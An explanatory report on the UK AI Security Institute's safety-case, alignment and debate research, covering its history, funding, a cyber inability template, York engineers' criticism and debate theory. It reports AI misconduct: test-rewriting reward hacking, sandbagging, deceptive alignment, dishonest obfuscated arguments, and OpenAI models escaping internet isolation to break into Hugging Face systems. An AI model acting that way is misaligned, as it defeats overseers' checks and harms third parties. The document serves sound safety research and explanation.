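# Why the UK AI Security Institute does its own alignment and safety-case research

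## The institute, its research teams and the question of why they exist

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it took its present name on 14 February 2025. It is best known for testing new models from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It often tests these models before their public release, and it reports its findings to ministers. It does not make rules or issue licences. On GOV.UK, the institute says its mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and that it also develops and tests ways to reduce those risks.

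Some of that mitigation work resembles research done at AI companies and in university computer science departments. From 2024 the institute built teams that write arguments for why an AI system is safe, study how one AI system could check another, and look for mathematical guarantees about how a trained system will behave. Governments seldom do this kind of research themselves, and it is not obvious why the UK government does.

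### Alignment, scalable oversight and safety cases

Alignment means making an AI system reliably do what its developers and users intend, even when nobody can check it closely. Suppose a programmer asks an AI system to repair some software so that it passes its tests. Instead of fixing the fault, a misaligned system might rewrite the tests so that the faulty software passes, and a programmer who looks only at the test results would not notice. The same problem arises in training, because developers reward outputs that look good to a grader, and a grader who cannot tell a real repair from a fake one will reward both.

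Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. If a system writes fifty thousand lines of code overnight, no reviewer can read it all by morning, but a second AI system rewarded for finding faults could point to one suspicious line for a person to check. The institute has worked mostly on debate, a method in which AI systems argue or challenge each other's claims and a weaker judge, a person or a less capable model, decides.

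A safety case sets out, step by step, the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers in nuclear power and offshore oil wrote safety cases long before anyone did so for AI. For a chatbot, the main claim might be that releasing it to the public will not help a novice make a biological weapon. A narrower claim, that the model knows too little to be of use, would support the main one. The evidence might be an experiment in which novices with the chatbot planned no better than novices with a search engine. Laying out the argument this way helps critics find its weak points. For example, the novices may not have tried very hard or had enough time, and the next version of the model may know more.

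That chatbot argument works only while the model is too weak to do the harm. Once a model is capable enough, its developer needs some other argument, for instance that the model is aligned and will not do the harm although it could. Evidence for that is hard to come by if people cannot check the model's work, which is the problem that scalable oversight is meant to solve. So a team that starts by asking what a safety case for a very capable system would look like can arrive at alignment research fairly quickly. (The institute also studies how to contain models that nobody has shown to be trustworthy, a separate field that goes by the name of AI control.)

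### From taskforce to institute

The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Sunak and the heads of three frontier developers: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that they told him AI's abilities were accelerating and "the pace of development was surprising even to them". The government had almost nobody who could check this. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, arrived that June to chair the body that became the institute. A year later, he wrote in the institute's *Fourth progress report* that he had found only one AI researcher working for the science department, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who advised the secretary of state on AI policy.

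The main dates since then are these:

- April 2023: The government created the AI Foundation Model Taskforce. Its aim, according to Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, was to build the first team inside a G7 government that could evaluate the risks of frontier AI. In September it became the Frontier AI Taskforce.
- November 2023: At an international summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak announced that the taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute. The institute kept the taskforce's safety research and testing. The taskforce's other jobs, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening British AI capability, went to policy officials in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the institute's parent department.
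- 2024: The technical staff passed thirty by May, when Geoffrey Irving was one of three research directors, and during the year the institute set up a team to work on safety cases.
- 14 February 2025: Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the new name, AI Security Institute.
- May 2025: The institute's alignment team published its research agenda, which set out the problems it wanted solved and how it proposed to go about them.
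- July 2025: The institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund that pays outside researchers to work on alignment.
- 22 July 2026: The government announced that the institute would move from DSIT to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government.

People disagree about how much changed with the new name. At the launch in 2023, the government said the institute would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. In 2025 it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which eWeek called a significant departure from the original mandate. Kyle, however, said the work "won't change". He seems to have been right about the alignment research, which addresses the risk of losing control of AI. Both the research agenda and the Alignment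 Project came within six months of the new name.

### Size, money and place in government

The institute now has over 100 technical staff, as well as people in policy, operations and strategy. In its last annual report, published in July 2026, DSIT (2026) said the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and secured access agreements with the major frontier developers. The institute describes itself as the largest government team in the world working on AI safety and security research. Its director is Henry de Zoete, a technology investor who used to advise the prime minister on AI, and Hogarth is still the chair.

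DSIT (2025) allotted the institute £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year for the following four years, which it described as enough to maintain current operations. That is not a large sum for public science. The National Measurement System, the laboratories that keep Britain's units of measurement accurate, had nearly twice as much in 2025/26. On 24 October 2026 the Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, promised the institute an additional £120 million, equal to two years of the planned budget (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The chancellor, John Healey, included the sum in his Budget four days later (Koopman, *Budget 2026*, 2026). The Treasury said the money was for testing, research and the development of technical standards, and did not mention alignment separately.

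These totals cover the whole institute, including its testing work. The AI Security Institute's "About" page also lists more than £15 million in grants for outside researchers and priority access to publicly funded supercomputers worth over £1.5 billion. The page gives the budget as £66 million a year, but that figure is for 2025/26 and is out of date.

The institute's website is also out of date about its parent department, which is now the Cabinet Office. The home page still describes the AI Security Institute as a research organisation within DSIT, as does the foot of a page posted as recently as 30 November 2026, the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* by de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). The government moved responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office and divided DSIT's functions among other departments, as set out in its fact sheet of 22 July 2026,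 *Machinery of Government changes*. The institute's GOV.UK entry also lists the Cabinet Office as its parent department. The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies Whitehall, places responsibility for AI in the Cabinet Office and a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. That new office contains an "AI Taskforce", which shares only its name with the taskforce of 2023.

The institute was close to the prime minister well before the move. Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI until the end of September 2026; she is now its vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The move also came too late to explain the research, because the safety-case team, the alignment agenda and the Alignment Project all began while the institute was part of DSIT.

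### Why the research is unusual

The institute's alignment and safety-case research is unusual for a government because of the kind of science it is and who could use it. Government science is otherwise normal in Britain, which pays for a weather service, a space agency and measurement laboratories, and few people ask why.

Safety cases are the clearest example. In industries that use them, the company that runs a dangerous system writes the argument that it is safe, and a regulator assesses that argument. The operator of a British nuclear power station, for instance, has to explain why the station is safe, and inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation look for flaws in the explanation. This division of labour makes sense because the operator knows the plant and has to pay for any changes, while the regulator can refuse permission. One would therefore expect a government AI body to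 review safety cases written by companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

The institute is not a regulator, as ministers said in its founding policy paper. It cannot require a company to write a safety case, and it cannot stop a release if the safety case is poor. Frontier developers let it test their models voluntarily. In a 2026 letter about an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a UK parliamentary committee asked the government whether voluntary commitments from frontier developers were still sufficient or whether it was considering additional statutory requirements.

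Ministers sometimes describe the institute in terms that suggest more power than it has. In October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, began his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) with the factory inspectorate of 1833. Parliament sent out four inspectors for thousands of mills because earlier laws had achieved little without anyone able to enforce them. Narayan concluded that the state needs institutions with deep expertise as well as laws, and he praised the institute's "over a hundred exceptional technical experts". The comparison is fair on expertise, but the institute, unlike the factory inspectors, has no Act of Parliament to enforce.

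So the institute's researchers do work that would normally fall to developers. They write safety cases, or parts of them, about models that other organisations build, and some of this work concerns systems that do not exist yet. The alignment research is even further from a regulator's role. A new training method is useful only to those who train models, and at the frontier that means a handful of companies, most of them American, which employ their own alignment researchers and can pay them much more than a civil service salary.

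Testing models does not obviously require alignment or safety-case research either. An evaluator can find out whether a model can help with a cyber attack without knowing how to train a safer one. Hogarth's progress report of May 2024 seems to have been written with that narrower job in mind. He described the institute's goal as measuring risks at the frontier, and presented three "products": safety tests, an open-source software library for running such tests, and an international survey of the science of AI risk. He mentioned neither alignment research nor safety cases. Yet Irving was already a research director, the safety-case work followed within months, and the institute now lists "advancing solutions like safeguards, alignment, and control" beside monitoring and evaluation as one of the main parts of its technical research.

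### Three candidate explanations

The mandate explanation is that the teams do this kind of research because ministers asked for it when they set up the institute.

One explanation is that the institute hired people who had already spent years on these problems, and they continued that work in government. The most important of these hires was Irving, who had worked on debate at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

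One explanation is that a government body was a sensible place to do the work because the institute's agreements with frontier developers let its researchers see unreleased models and development methods that academics cannot.

All three explanations could be true together, since a minister can ask for research that only certain people know how to do and that requires special access. But they have different implications. If the mandate is the main reason for the research, other governments' institutes with similar instructions should have similar teams. If the recruits are the main reason, the research should change when they leave. If access is the main reason, the papers should rely on material that outsiders could not have seen.

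## Safety cases: how the institute builds and tests them

The institute borrowed its definition of a safety case from the Ministry of Defence. The ministry's Defence Standard 00-56 requires the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" for one use of the system in one setting. Evidence that a helicopter is safe to fly over land, for example, does not show that it can land safely on a ship. Likewise, a safety case for a model that people can reach only through a company's website, with the company's filters in place, does not cover the same model once anyone can download it.

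### Safety cases in nuclear power and offshore oil

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) date the first formal use of safety cases in Britain to 1965, in the nuclear industry. The offshore oil industry adopted them after explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform, in July 1988 and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that operators write safety cases, and regulations of 1992 required them to. A platform's operator has to identify what could go wrong, such as a gas leak near the crew's quarters, and explain what it has done to make each accident less likely or less deadly. The operator may not run the platform unless the regulator accepts its safety case.

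In Britain the operator usually has to show that the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", not that there is no risk. This means adding protection until the cost of the next measure would be grossly out of proportion to the improvement in safety. Work on the safety case starts while the plant is still being designed, and the operator has to keep it up to date until the plant is taken out of service.

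A safety case can still be worthless, a problem safety engineers call "paper safety". In 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, drawn up between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who reviewed the accident, found that the safety case had missed the danger that brought the aircraft down, largely because the people working on it assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of service must be safe.

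The institute's researchers have described a process for frontier AI that happens mostly inside the developer. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues have a writer pass the safety case to a red team, whose job is to find flaws in it. The red team either sends it back with comments or passes it on to a decision-maker, who can also send it back. The developer might bring in an outside red team, and the researchers imagine companies one day publishing safety cases in some form. But unlike an oil platform's regulator, who has no commercial interest in the oil, the decision-maker works for the company that wants to release the model.

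### The plan of August 2024

AISI set out its programme in August 2024 in Irving's post *Safety cases at AISI*. Irving argued that capability tests would not be enough for much longer. They could still show that the models of 2024 lacked the abilities needed for, say, an irreversible loss of human control, but they might not show that for much more capable models. A safety argument would then have to replace the tests, and nobody knew how to write one in full.

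The institute therefore proposed to write safety-case sketches, which are incomplete arguments about future models that rely on guesses where evidence does not exist yet. Irving's example was a safety case for AI control, where a red team tries to defeat the system that contains a model. A useful sketch has to specify where the model runs, which controls are in place and whether the red team gets repeated attempts. Some of the guesses will be wrong, but critics can find flaws more easily in a specific argument than in a general one. The institute also planned to use templates, which are more general and leave blanks for a developer to fill in.

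The institute wanted to be a hub for this work. It planned to write sketches, advise companies and outside groups that wrote their own, and look for flaws in other people's. It had already begun working with two frontier developers, which it did not name. It was also working with three research groups: Apollo Research, on testing models by examining their internal workings; Redwood Research, on AI control; and the Centre for the Governance of AI, on what sorts of evidence a safety case needs. It was working with another unnamed organisation on automating safety research.

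Irving was open about how much researchers disagreed. Some doubted that models would ever try to subvert safety measures, and some thought only mathematical proof would be good enough. Others expected progress to level off before models became dangerous, in which case the sketches would be wasted effort. The institute replied that it was better to prepare for both possibilities. Progress has not levelled off since. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), the institute wrote that rapid gains in capability had outpaced several practices for managing the risk.

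In planning this work, the institute was talking to researchers in system safety, the engineering discipline that safety cases come from, but it advertised for machine-learning scientists first. This matters for the criticism that came later.

### A template for arguing that a model cannot help hackers

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) worked through an inability argument in detail, applying it to cyber attacks. This is a safety case that rests on the claim that a model is not capable enough to cause the harm in question. Three of the seven authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and four at the institute. Developers already make this argument without writing it down. The institute wrote in *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* that anyone who uses capability tests to show that a system is safe is relying on it.

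Goemans and colleagues used a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence, which lays out a safety case as a tree with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. A claim is a statement that could be true or false, such as "this model cannot help a beginner break into a power company". Evidence is something a reader can inspect, like a set of test scores or an expert's report. An argument is the reasoning for why a claim is true if the claims below it are true.

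Most of the arguments in the template use either decomposition or substitution. Decomposition splits a broad claim into parts. For example, a developer can argue that a model poses no serious cyber risk by listing the possible attacks and ruling out each one, which works only if the list is complete. Substitution replaces something hard to observe with something easier to test. A developer might argue that a model is bad at finding weaknesses in real computer systems because it is bad at finding them in a set of exercises, but the exercises have to resemble the real systems for this to work. The template includes each of these conditions as a "side-claim" that needs its own support. It also includes "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence.

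The developer's top claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. In a complete safety case, this would be one branch among several, alongside branches for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control. The template does not specify how much risk is acceptable, which its authors regard as a decision for others. They also express the threshold in words rather than as a probability, because they thought a number would suggest more precision than anyone could achieve.

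**Threat scenarios.** The template separates familiar kinds of attack from new ones. For the familiar kinds, the developer writes scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the main scenario, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The model counts as dangerous if it raises the non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier up. The developer has to cover at least the easiest scenarios, on the reasoning that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This reasoning seems right for the skill an attacker gains but less so for the number of attacks, since a model that teaches an expert nothing might still let them attack a hundred targets in the time they used to need for one. The template lists larger and more frequent attacks among its unsolved problems.

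**Proxy tasks.** The developer can't test a model on a working power station, so it uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters. These are easy to mark because the solver either finds the string or doesn't. The developer also gives the challenges to people to learn what a score means.

**Test results.** Suppose the developer has forty challenges in finding weaknesses, and gets the following results. All the numbers are invented.

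| Who attempted the challenges | Solved, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Non-experts with a search engine | 5 |
| Non-experts with the model | 8 |
| The model alone, with software tools | 6 |
| The model alone, after extra training on similar challenges | 11 |
| Cybersecurity apprentices with a search engine | 20 |

The developer sets the danger threshold at 15, to leave a margin below the apprentices' 20. The best result involving the model is 11, which supports the claim that the model cannot turn a non-expert into an apprentice, at least at finding weaknesses. The developer repeats the exercise for exploiting weaknesses, then for the other scenarios, and works back up the tree to the top claim.

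The developer tests the model working on its own because an attacker with some technical skill could build it into an automated agent, which might do better than a person typing questions. The developer also gives the model extra training because stopping at 6 would have badly underestimated what the model could do, and an attacker might not stop there. Goemans and colleagues want developers to keep improving the prompts, tools and training until further effort makes little difference. Training also offers some protection against sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly in a test, although Goemans and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were very unlikely to be capable of that.

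Several doubts remain. A developer in a hurry to release might pick challenges that its model is bad at. Volunteers in a study may not try as hard as criminals. A hostile government might train the model on a private collection of software flaws, which could push the score well past 11. And a developer may not know about some attack methods because governments keep them secret. The paper suggests working with national cybersecurity authorities on this last problem, which is easier for a team inside government than for one at a university.

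New kinds of attack are harder still, because the developer cannot list them in advance. The template instead has the developer watch for them after release, revise the safety case when one appears, and have a procedure for taking the model offline. The authors admit that the harm could come faster than the response, and that companies have strong reasons not to switch off a product. A developer that has released the model for anyone to download cannot switch it off.

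An inability argument that works now will not work for long. AISI warned that confidence in such an argument should fall as test scores approach the threshold. If the next model in the invented example solves 14 challenges, it is still below the threshold of 15, but it might have solved 16 from a slightly different set, so its score offers little reassurance.

OpenAI's strongest models are now well beyond that point, and OpenAI could hardly write an inability argument about them. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, its models got around the controls that cut them off from the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

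### From one team to several

The institute had expected inability arguments to stop working as models became more capable. For models of middling capability, it planned safety cases that combined inability with safeguards against misuse. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, published in 2025 by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, some of them at the institute, illustrates this approach. In this type of safety case, the developer accepts that the model could help a wrongdoer but argues that safeguards, such as training the model to refuse and filtering its answers, will prevent this. The best evidence comes from people who try hard to get past the safeguards. The argument still relies partly on inability, because safeguards against users are little help if the model can cause the harm on its own initiative. For models that might do so, the institute wrote sketches based on control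 and, later, on debate.

These arguments need different evidence, which is roughly why the institute split its safety-case team. Irving explained the decision in *Reflections on AISI*, which he wrote as he prepared to leave. He ordered risks from those already present to those that have yet to appear. Misuse is among those already present. Developers broadly agree on how someone might misuse a model to make a biological weapon, and they have put defences in place, so the institute's researchers can spend their time trying to break those defences.

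When the institute started work on loss of control, no developer had any defences to attack, so one team of researchers had to build a mock defence while another tried to beat it. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitoring of this kind. Irving called alignment "subtler still". Researchers who break filters and researchers who look for a proof about training may both contribute to a safety case, but they have little reason to share a team.

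The split also changed Irving's work. At first he spent about 80 per cent of his time on safety cases and the rest on broader advice. By the end he spent about 20 per cent on alignment and the rest advising most of the institute's research teams. So the safety-case team served mainly as a starting point for several of the institute's later programmes, rather than as a permanent part of the institute.

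### Criticism from safety engineers

In March 2026 Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at York, argued that AI researchers had adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. They were writing about the whole field, including work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apollo Research, and some of their sharpest examples don't involve the institute. But they discuss several of the institute's papers and criticise the cyber template directly.

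Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that AI developers usually start their safety arguments too late. The maker of an aircraft engine bases its safety argument on the decisions its engineers made from the first design onwards, and tests are only one part of that argument. In AI, the argument usually starts with a finished model and concludes that it is safe to release because testers found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues want developers to begin much earlier by keeping a log of hazards, recording what they did about each one (such as taking material about weapons out of the training data), and naming someone who accepts whatever risk is left.

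This criticism is fair to the cyber template, which Goemans and colleagues wrote for decisions about release, but less fair to what the institute's researchers have said elsewhere. Goemans and colleagues also expected safety cases to help decide whether to start or continue training, and Buhl and colleagues describe a developer updating a safety case throughout development. The institute has also written that a full safety case would cover a company's safety culture and how it trains its staff. These are passing remarks, though, and nobody at the institute had worked them out in nearly as much detail as the cyber template.

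Events have since strengthened the York argument. The model that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face break-in was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so a safety case about release would not have covered it. By October 2026 the institute was also writing that risks now emerge earlier, "during AI development itself".

Feakins and colleagues also object that the template's claim about new kinds of cyber attack has evidence beneath it but no argument. They are right, because the monitoring, the revision procedure and the emergency procedure sit directly under the claim, and nothing in the notation connects them to it. A critic could reasonably call that a drafting error, since the accompanying text does give a reason, namely that nobody can list new attacks in advance. But that reason is not good enough to support the claim that the risk is acceptable. A plan to respond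 to an attack is evidence that the developer will respond, but the risk may still be unacceptable if the attack does its damage within hours. Writing out the missing argument would have made this gap obvious, which supports the engineers' approach.

Feakins and colleagues also offer an argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a more elaborate system that is common in British military aviation. It covers two hazards: help with weapons of mass destruction, and "deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves well only while it is under observation. The argument runs from early training to monitoring after release, and would leave a better record than anything in the cyber template. However, it still depends on the same tests and training methods whose reliability is in question. Their worked example on weapons deals with the imperfections of one training method by adding another. Developers can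 use established engineering methods to organise evidence that a model is not deceiving its testers, but they first need alignment research to produce that evidence.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research made a different objection in 2025. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. The Nimrod shows what can go wrong when people set out to write down why something is safe. Defeaters and red teams are meant to guard against this and probably help, but inside a company the writer and the red team have the same employer.

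### Whether the institute could judge arguments it helped to design

If Parliament ever gives the institute or a successor the power to refuse a release, its staff would assess safety cases that followed templates their colleagues had helped to write. A developer that had completed the template could fairly complain if they rejected its case. The assessors would also tend to miss the same problems as the template. For example, the cyber template gives no evidence for its assumption that weak testing and sandbagging are the only important reasons for a misleadingly low score. Someone who had helped to write the template would be less likely than an outsider to question that assumption.

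There is currently no such conflict, because no developer has to submit anything. In an October 2026 post, AISI wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". But it also hopes that the practices it develops with companies will later inform formal technical standards. Regulators often check companies against standards, so the conflict could still arise, perhaps fairly soon.

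Regulators in other industries also tell companies what they expect. The Office for Nuclear Regulation publishes the principles its inspectors use, and they can still reject a weak safety case. But they leave the argument itself to the operator. A template goes further than a set of principles, although the developer still has to choose the scenarios, set the thresholds and produce the results. A sketch goes further again, because the people who write it choose the argument and guess the details too. So the objection has some force, and the sensible response would be to keep future assessors apart from the people who wrote the sketches. The institute still has good reason to write sketches, because assessors need to know how these arguments fail and there are few other ways to learn.

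Assessors with no connection to the work may be hard to find. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations that would examine the company's models and safeguards: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their terms include disclosing conflicts of interest and observing "cool off periods". Apollo, however, was one of the institute's first partners on safety cases, as was Redwood Research. Redwood and METR together published an outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The institute is one of a few organisations that repeatedly act as writers, critics and judges.

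### What developers have adopted

Two frontier developers included safety cases in their plans before the institute published its own work on them. By August 2024 Anthropic had included "affirmative cases" in a sketch of its rules for a more capable class of model, and Google DeepMind had made a "safety case with red team validation" one of the levels of protection in its framework. Later that year Anthropic said that safety-case methods had inspired an update to its policy. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison from 2025, quotes a requirement for an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them. The institute's papers may still have helped these companies work out what to write.

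OpenAI took longer to adopt safety cases. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a process in which OpenAI staff wrote one report on whether a model had crossed a danger threshold and another on whether the safeguards were strong enough. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed both and advised the company's leaders on whether to release the model. Much of the material for a safety case was split between the two reports, and the process dealt mainly with release.

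On 28 September 2026, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI called this ideal an "aspirational north star" and doubted that anyone could yet make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

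OpenAI described its current process on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before it is released to the public. Each review covers both the model and its safeguards. Safety cases are meant to inform such decisions, but the reviews are not themselves safety cases, which OpenAI said in September it was still building towards. At the research stage, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not think it can yet count on alignment alone to prevent harm. It has to rely more on alignment once staff start using the model outside that isolation. 日本時事新聞 reported that OpenAI will stop training or hold back a release if the evidence is insufficient. The Safety Advisory Group can check these decisions, under the supervision of a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

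OpenAI's approach addresses the York researchers' complaint about timing better than the institute's own template did, because the reviews begin long before release. But unlike the offshore system, it gives nobody outside the company the power to refuse approval. OpenAI gathers the evidence and its own staff review it.

Little documented evidence links the institute to OpenAI's interest in safety cases. In 2024 the institute was working on sketches with two unnamed frontier developers, and OpenAI may have been one of them. Sandhini Agarwal, who is named as an author on a 2025 OpenAI model card, gave Goemans and colleagues feedback or other input on the cyber template. Someone at OpenAI therefore probably knew about the work, but this doesn't show that it changed the company's mind. The Hugging Face break-in seems a likelier cause. OpenAI's September post came less than three months after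 it, and the company has said that it tightened its requirements for training, testing and release because of the incident.

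## Debate: using one AI system to check another

Debate is meant to help people grade AI work they cannot check on their own, so that a safety case can rely on training based on those grades. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while all three worked at OpenAI. The institute's researchers have since worked on the theory, mostly on a flaw that others found in the original debate game.

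### How the game works

Two AI systems, which researchers usually call Alice and Bob, each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A judge, who may know far less than either system, reads the exchange and picks a winner, so one system's gain is the other's loss. A developer trains both systems on the results of many such games, much as Google DeepMind trained AlphaZero to play Go by having it play against itself. After training, the developer can use the opening answers without running the debate.

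Irving and colleagues give the example of two debaters advising someone on a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes two weeks. The judge never compares beaches, prices or flights, because Alice would have used a better objection to Bali if she had one. A single line of argument between strong players is therefore evidence about all the arguments they left out. A player who changes their proposal to Hawaii halfway through has conceded the point and should lose.

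Alice and Bob can choose what to argue for, and can even agree, whereas in school debating somebody has to defend the wrong side. The hope is that training will teach both to tell the truth, because a player who lies gives the other an easy way to win. This depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues regarded as a question for experiments.

### What a weak judge can settle in theory

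In theory, a judge who can only make quick checks can settle questions that would take them longer than the age of the universe to work through. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below 2^100, a number with 31 digits. Alice gives a total and says how many of the primes are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two, and Bob chooses again. After a hundred rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

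The precise result uses complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. The judge is a polynomial-time algorithm H, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. How much it can settle depends on the help it gets:

- With no help, the judge computes H(q). It can settle the problems in the class P, which a computer can solve quickly.
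- With one AI system supplying an answer x, the judge checks whether H(q, x) holds. This reaches NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check once somebody has found them.
- With two systems debating, Alice needs a first statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further reply, and so on until H accepts. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, this reaches PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

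The theorem is that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer. The proof is short because computer scientists already knew that every PSPACE problem has this alternating form. They also believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, although nobody has proved it.

Optimal play is a big assumption because it means the players have unlimited computing power. The theorem also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake.

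Irving and colleagues tried a small version of the game with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that could see only a few pixels of each image. It identified 59.4% of the digits from six randomly chosen pixels and 48.2% from four. In the debate, two players who could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest player won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four. When the liar did not have to commit to a particular false digit in advance, those figures fell to 74.4% and 59.7%.

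The judge did better when the players chose pixels competitively, and much better when the liar had to commit to one answer. But the players could not lie about a pixel, and the judge was weak only because it could not see the rest of the picture. A person judging a long proof may be unable to follow it even with every page available.

### The flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tried the game with people. The debaters argued about physics problems in front of judges who had passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong. Dishonest debaters soon found ways to cheat, such as dodging questions or making a vague statement and later claiming to have meant whatever suited them. The researchers changed the rules to prevent this. One new rule was cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier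 in the debate that doesn't know how the argument has gone since.

They could not fix what they called obfuscated arguments, in which the dishonest player splits a false claim into so many plausible steps that the honest player cannot find the flawed one, even though both know there must be one.

Such an argument is easy to build. Suppose Alice is defending a false conclusion. She picks a statement that is about 50% likely to be true, and claims both that it is true and that it implies her conclusion. Since the conclusion is false, exactly one of these claims is false, but neither she nor Bob knows which. She then splits each claim again in the same way. After ten rounds, she has a proof with 1,024 steps, of which 1,023 are correct.

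Bob may be certain that the conclusion is false, perhaps because he solved the problem another way. But he can only guess which half of the proof to attack each time, so on average he reaches the false step in one debate out of 1,024. In the others, the judge checks a step, finds nothing wrong with it and rewards Alice. The results would look almost identical for an honest proof of the same length. The developer would need to run about 3,070 debates on this one question to have a 95% chance of catching the flaw even once. A proof that took twenty rounds of splitting would have over a million steps.

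Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography, the 617-digit number RSA-2048. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody is known to have found its factors. A liar can claim that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. The honest player would have to know where a factor lies to say which half of the claim is false. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could learn to distrust this particular trick, but their physics debates produced obfuscated arguments that they could not tell apart from honest ones.

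This undermines the PSPACE theorem as a guide to practice. An unlimited Bob would find the bad step, but a real one has limited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust conclusions only for problems in a much smaller class, MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who may toss coins. In May 2025, UK AISI wrote in its alignment agenda that, because of this problem, debate is not expected in theory to converge on even approximate honesty.

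### Doubly-efficient debate: write everything down

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoided the problem by making Alice show all her work. They did this at Google DeepMind, before Irving joined the institute. The method is "doubly efficient" because an honest player needs only a reasonable amount of computing and the judge needs much less. The simplest version goes like this:

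1. Everyone agrees on a procedure for answering the question. Some of its steps may call for human judgement.
2. Alice carries out the whole procedure and writes down the result of every step.
3. Bob reads what she wrote and names one step that he says is wrong.
4. The judge checks that step and nothing else. If it is wrong, Alice loses, and if it is right, Bob loses.

Alice's 1,024-step proof no longer works, because Bob can check every step himself with about as much computation as it takes to write them. If the procedure takes T steps, each honest player needs computing time proportional to T log T, and the number of questions a human must answer for the judge does not depend on T.

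Many of those questions have no definite answer. In the paper's example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn, and the procedure says to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Reasonable people will disagree about whether some studies have such flaws. So Alice has to estimate the share of human raters who would find a flaw in a study, say three-quarters. If Bob disputes her estimate, the judge asks the raters. Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to three-quarters, and otherwise Bob wins. If Bob accepts the estimate, the players make a random draw that gives the study a three-quarters chance of counting as flawed, and Alice moves on. Each player supplies half of the randomness so that neither can rig the draw.

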